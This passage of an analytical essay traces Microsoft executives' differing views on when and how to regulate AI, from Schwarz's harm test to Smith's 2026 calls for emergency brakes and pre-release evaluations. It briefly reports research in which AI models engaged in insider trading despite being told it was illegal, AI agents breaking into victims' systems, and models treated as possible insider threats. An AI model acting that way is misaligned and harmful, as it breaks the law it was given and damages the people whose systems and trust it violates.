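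### The comparison with Nadella

In January 2024, Klaus Schwab, the World Economic Forum's founder, asked Nadella in Davos what rebuilding trust meant for the technology industry. Nadella said the biggest lesson was to think about a technology's benefits and its unintended consequences together, "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up". Tim Hinchliffe, who had transcribed Schwarz's remarks on waiting for harm eight months earlier, reported the exchange the same day in The Sociable's *Microsoft CEO contradicts his own chief economist* (2024) and wrote that Schwarz had said "the complete opposite".

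HackerNoon also published the article, under the narrower headline *Microsoft CEO and Chief Economist Disagree on Regulation Timing for New Technologies*. But Nadella had given no view on when governments should regulate. He was mainly describing how companies should build products, advice they could follow even in a country with no AI law. He said the industry's "license to operate" depended on building them this way, because the world would no longer tolerate companies that released products without having "thought through safety, trust, equity".

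Nadella said the way forward was to combine private innovation and "a safety-first approach to engineering" with regulation that amplifies the benefits of technology and dampens its unintended consequences. A government could introduce such regulation before or after the first harm. His words suggest that he favours acting early, but not that he rejects the harm test.

Some tension remains between Schwarz's and Nadella's views. Schwarz wanted to wait because nobody could predict where problems would appear, whereas Nadella expected engineers to think about unintended consequences from the start. If engineers can do that well, lawmakers could ask them what they foresee, which weakens Schwarz's reason for waiting. If they can't, Nadella's approach will miss the problems that matter most. Hinchliffe's case would have been stronger had he used the Blueprint, in which Microsoft asked governments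 themselves to act before harm occurred.

### Critics of Schwarz and critics of the Blueprint

Some people objected to Schwarz's remarks without comparing him with anyone else at Microsoft. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, posted the headline of Hinchliffe's original report and said the technology industry's talk about AI was "getting more unhinged by the day", but he did not say what was wrong with the harm test.

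Eight days after the panel, emmjay (2023), a user of a computer security forum, answered Schwarz in *Harm first, regulate later* with the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that regulators grounded worldwide after two crashes killed 346 people. The case shows how harmful it can be to learn from disasters. But it is a poor example of waiting to regulate, because the US aviation regulator had certified the aircraft before it carried passengers, without catching the fault.

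Critics of the Blueprint instead feared "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Kahn explained why the fear was plausible in May 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google sold access to tightly controlled models and already faced competition from open-source models, which in many cases could mimic what the large ones did. Microsoft was proposing know-your-customer rules that open-source developers could hardly follow. It also owned the kind of data centre that would need a licence, and it planned to invest $10 billion in OpenAI.

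Microsoft answered that licensing would cover only a few frontier models, so most small developers would not need a licence. Altman, whose proposal Microsoft had endorsed, said OpenAI opposed regulatory capture and wanted the open-source community to thrive.

This answers only part of the criticism, because open-source models were catching up with frontier models. Smith later asked Congress to consider the problem, but he did not explain how the developer of a highly capable open-source model could follow the customer rules. Microsoft's proposal to give academics and nonprofits access to computing also would not help a start-up trying to compete with OpenAI.

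Observers have continued to suspect AI companies of having commercial motives for supporting safety rules, though such a motive does not make a rule wrong. In October 2026, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, described a debate about whether executives who wanted to slow AI development were trying to preserve their firms' lead.

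Critics of Schwarz thought governments would act too late, while critics of the Blueprint thought governments would burden the wrong companies. A sceptic who accepted both criticisms could conclude that Microsoft wanted freedom for its existing products and obstacles for its future rivals. Schwarz's remarks don't fit that theory well, because he opposed all early AI regulation, including rules that might have protected Microsoft.

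### Schwarz in Atlanta

Schwarz spoke about AI and productivity at an Atlanta Fed conference on 19 May 2025. He did not discuss when governments should regulate AI, and nobody asked him about it. Paula Tkac, the bank's research director, did relay a question about how to oversee the risks of AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

Schwarz answered that people should let AI do a task only "when we are certain" that it is safer and better at the work than "a better-than-average human" who normally does it. He thought AI was suited to approving routine expense reports, since human approvers often approve claims without checking them carefully and little could go wrong. Where there was "any meaningful risk at all", he wanted people to be "double sure, and triple sure".

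This standard is demanding. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a typical employee wrongly approves 20 of every 1,000 expense claims, a better-than-average one wrongly approves 10, and an AI system wrongly approves 15. The system would make fewer errors than the typical employee and cost less, so using it could easily pass a cost-benefit test, but it would still fail Schwarz's standard.

In Geneva, Schwarz wanted governments to see evidence of harm before they restricted AI, but in Atlanta he wanted evidence of safety before anyone relied on it. These positions are compatible if the Atlanta standard is advice to companies, but a law imposing it would regulate AI before there was evidence of harm. Schwarz did not say whom he meant by "we" or whether anyone should enforce the standard.

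Testing whether AI is safer than a careful human would not work as a safeguard against the spammers and election manipulators who worried Schwarz most in 2023, because they do not apply that test to their software. The test is also hard to apply to work that no human does now, because there is nobody to compare the AI with.

Schwarz was more specific about human supervision. He said that people who monitor a reliable machine lose their skills and stop paying attention, and he mentioned a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car whose backup driver had been reading. Airlines keep pilots trained so that they don't lose their skills, and airport security tests screeners' attention by sending its own staff through checkpoints with bombs. He expected high-risk AI to need similar arrangements. His point also applies to the Blueprint's safety brakes, since a brake that needs a human operator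 is useful only if that person is alert and knows how to use it.

Schwarz again compared AI to cars, although driving licences did not come up. He said early cars needed about an hour of repairs for every ten hours of driving, and he expected AI's false statements to become rarer just as breakdowns had. Another questioner mentioned research in which AI models engaged in insider trading despite being told it was illegal. Schwarz compared such a model to a runner who accidentally cuts across the grass, rather than one who takes drugs. He thought the model had conflicting objectives and was unable to balance them.

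### The proposed ban on state laws

A month later, Microsoft's lobbying raised a new question about its position. The Trump administration wanted to ban US states from regulating AI for ten years, and Congress was considering the ban as part of a budget bill. The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* repeated a Financial Times report that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies urging the Senate to pass it.

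The ban would have gone further than the harm test, because it would have stopped states from passing AI laws for a decade even if AI caused serious harm. Congress could still have acted, but it had not passed anything like the licensing regime Microsoft requested in 2023.

Microsoft's stated position was narrower than the ten-year ban. Fred Humphries, who ran its US government affairs, told the Guardian that the country should not have "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". He said Microsoft supported federal preemption for frontier models, where national law would override state law, while leaving states free to act in their traditional areas. He did not say whether the company had lobbied for the ban.

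Preempting state laws is consistent with the Blueprint if Congress passes a strong national law, because Microsoft had asked for a single regulator. Without such a law, preemption leaves frontier models with fewer rules than the states might have given them. The reported lobbying is therefore evidence against the idea that Microsoft consistently worked for early regulation, but it does not show that the company had adopted Schwarz's reasoning. A firm may oppose state laws because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the bill in July 2025.

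The Guardian saw an "apparent contradiction" between the reported lobbying and the views of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist. Horvitz said at a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that guidance, regulation and controls could make the field advance faster if "done properly".

The newspaper first reported that he had attacked Trump's plan. It corrected the story three days later, because he had been talking about regulation in general and had not criticised the ban. The contrast is therefore weaker than the original headline suggested.

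Horvitz had already expressed this view in April 2023, a few weeks before Schwarz's panel, when he told Fortune that he opposed a six-month pause in developing advanced AI and preferred to invest in "understanding and guiding and even regulating this technology". So Microsoft's chief scientist and its chief economist gave the public quite different impressions of regulation within a month of each other, before the company published a detailed policy.

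### Smith's complaint about rules without a rulebook

By the summer of 2026 the US government was restricting frontier models without a licensing law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to give only government-vetted partners early access to its GPT-5.6 models. Both restrictions had eased by July, when Smith gave Fortune an interview.

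Brad Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, that "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation". He thought the country already had regulation, "without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses could not plan. But he thought the government had been right to act against Anthropic's model, and he said that frontier models needed to be assessed before release.

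Smith's position here clearly matches the Blueprint's. He described the government's reason for acting as an urgent risk, and he did not say that officials should have waited until someone used the model to do damage.

Schwarz feared that early legislation would be badly aimed, but the episode also shows that a late, improvised response can be badly aimed, a risk he did not discuss in Geneva. A government that has no suitable law when a danger appears may use whatever power it has rather than wait for evidence. Smith said the only power available was an export control. Legal experts doubted that the decision would have survived a court challenge, because export controls were not designed for models that people around the world use over the internet.

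### Two emergency brakes

In October 2026 both Nadella and Smith called for an emergency brake on AI, but they meant different things. Nadella's was one of seven rules for companies that run AI models, according to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). He wanted companies to treat a model as a possible insider threat and to "trust the model the least". A Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), added that he thought those who deploy advanced AI should not simply rely on its makers' assurances. As in Davos, he was talking about what companies should do, and his seven rules were not a request for legislation.

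Smith wanted governments to act. In a BBC podcast released on 11 October, he complained that washing machines and cartons of milk were subject to more safety rules than AI. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, set out his three measures:

- a brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, both at the company running the model and in the cloud facilities it runs on;
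- a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell the victims when AI agents break into their systems;
- an assessment of frontier models by government evaluators, who would sign them off before release.

The first comes almost directly from the Blueprint, which also proposed a second way to intervene at the data centre. The second goes beyond it. In 2023 Smith had wanted licence holders to report problems to the government, but now he wanted victims to be told as well, as they are after a data breach.

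Incident reports would be useful under either view of when to regulate. They follow harm, so Schwarz could accept them once his test was met, and they would give lawmakers the evidence he wanted them to have. They would also help a government notice when that test had been met.

Two days after the podcast came out, Smith told reporters in Dublin that AI needed "real and effective safety standards" and that companies and governments should "act with urgency" to write them. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026), an AFP report, linked the growing concern to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. By then, someone who agreed with Schwarz could also have supported new rules, because models had broken into real systems. Smith's October remarks are therefore weaker evidence that he prefers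 early regulation than his comments in July, when he approved of action against a risk.

### Does Microsoft still ask for licences?

Microsoft seems to have stopped asking for licences by name, but Smith's third measure would have much the same effect, because developers would need a government evaluator's approval before releasing a frontier model. Smith called this the biggest and most important of his measures and compared it to inspecting milk and certifying passenger aircraft. He also said that voluntary pledges were no longer enough.

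Smith's October remarks, as reported, only partly resemble Microsoft's 2023 proposals. He did not repeat the requests for a new US agency and for licensed data centres. He also presented the third measure as a question of whether evaluators should sign off models, and it is unclear from the published accounts what would happen to a model that failed. Licensing does not appear in any headline on Microsoft's policy blog, *Responsible AI*, from November 2025 to October 2026, though headlines are weak evidence of what a company asks for in private. There is also no known announcement that Microsoft has abandoned the idea.

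Smith wanted Britain to lead on the new rules because he thought its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models. But The Jerusalem Post noted that the institute examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the country would consider regulating advanced models if this system proved insufficient.
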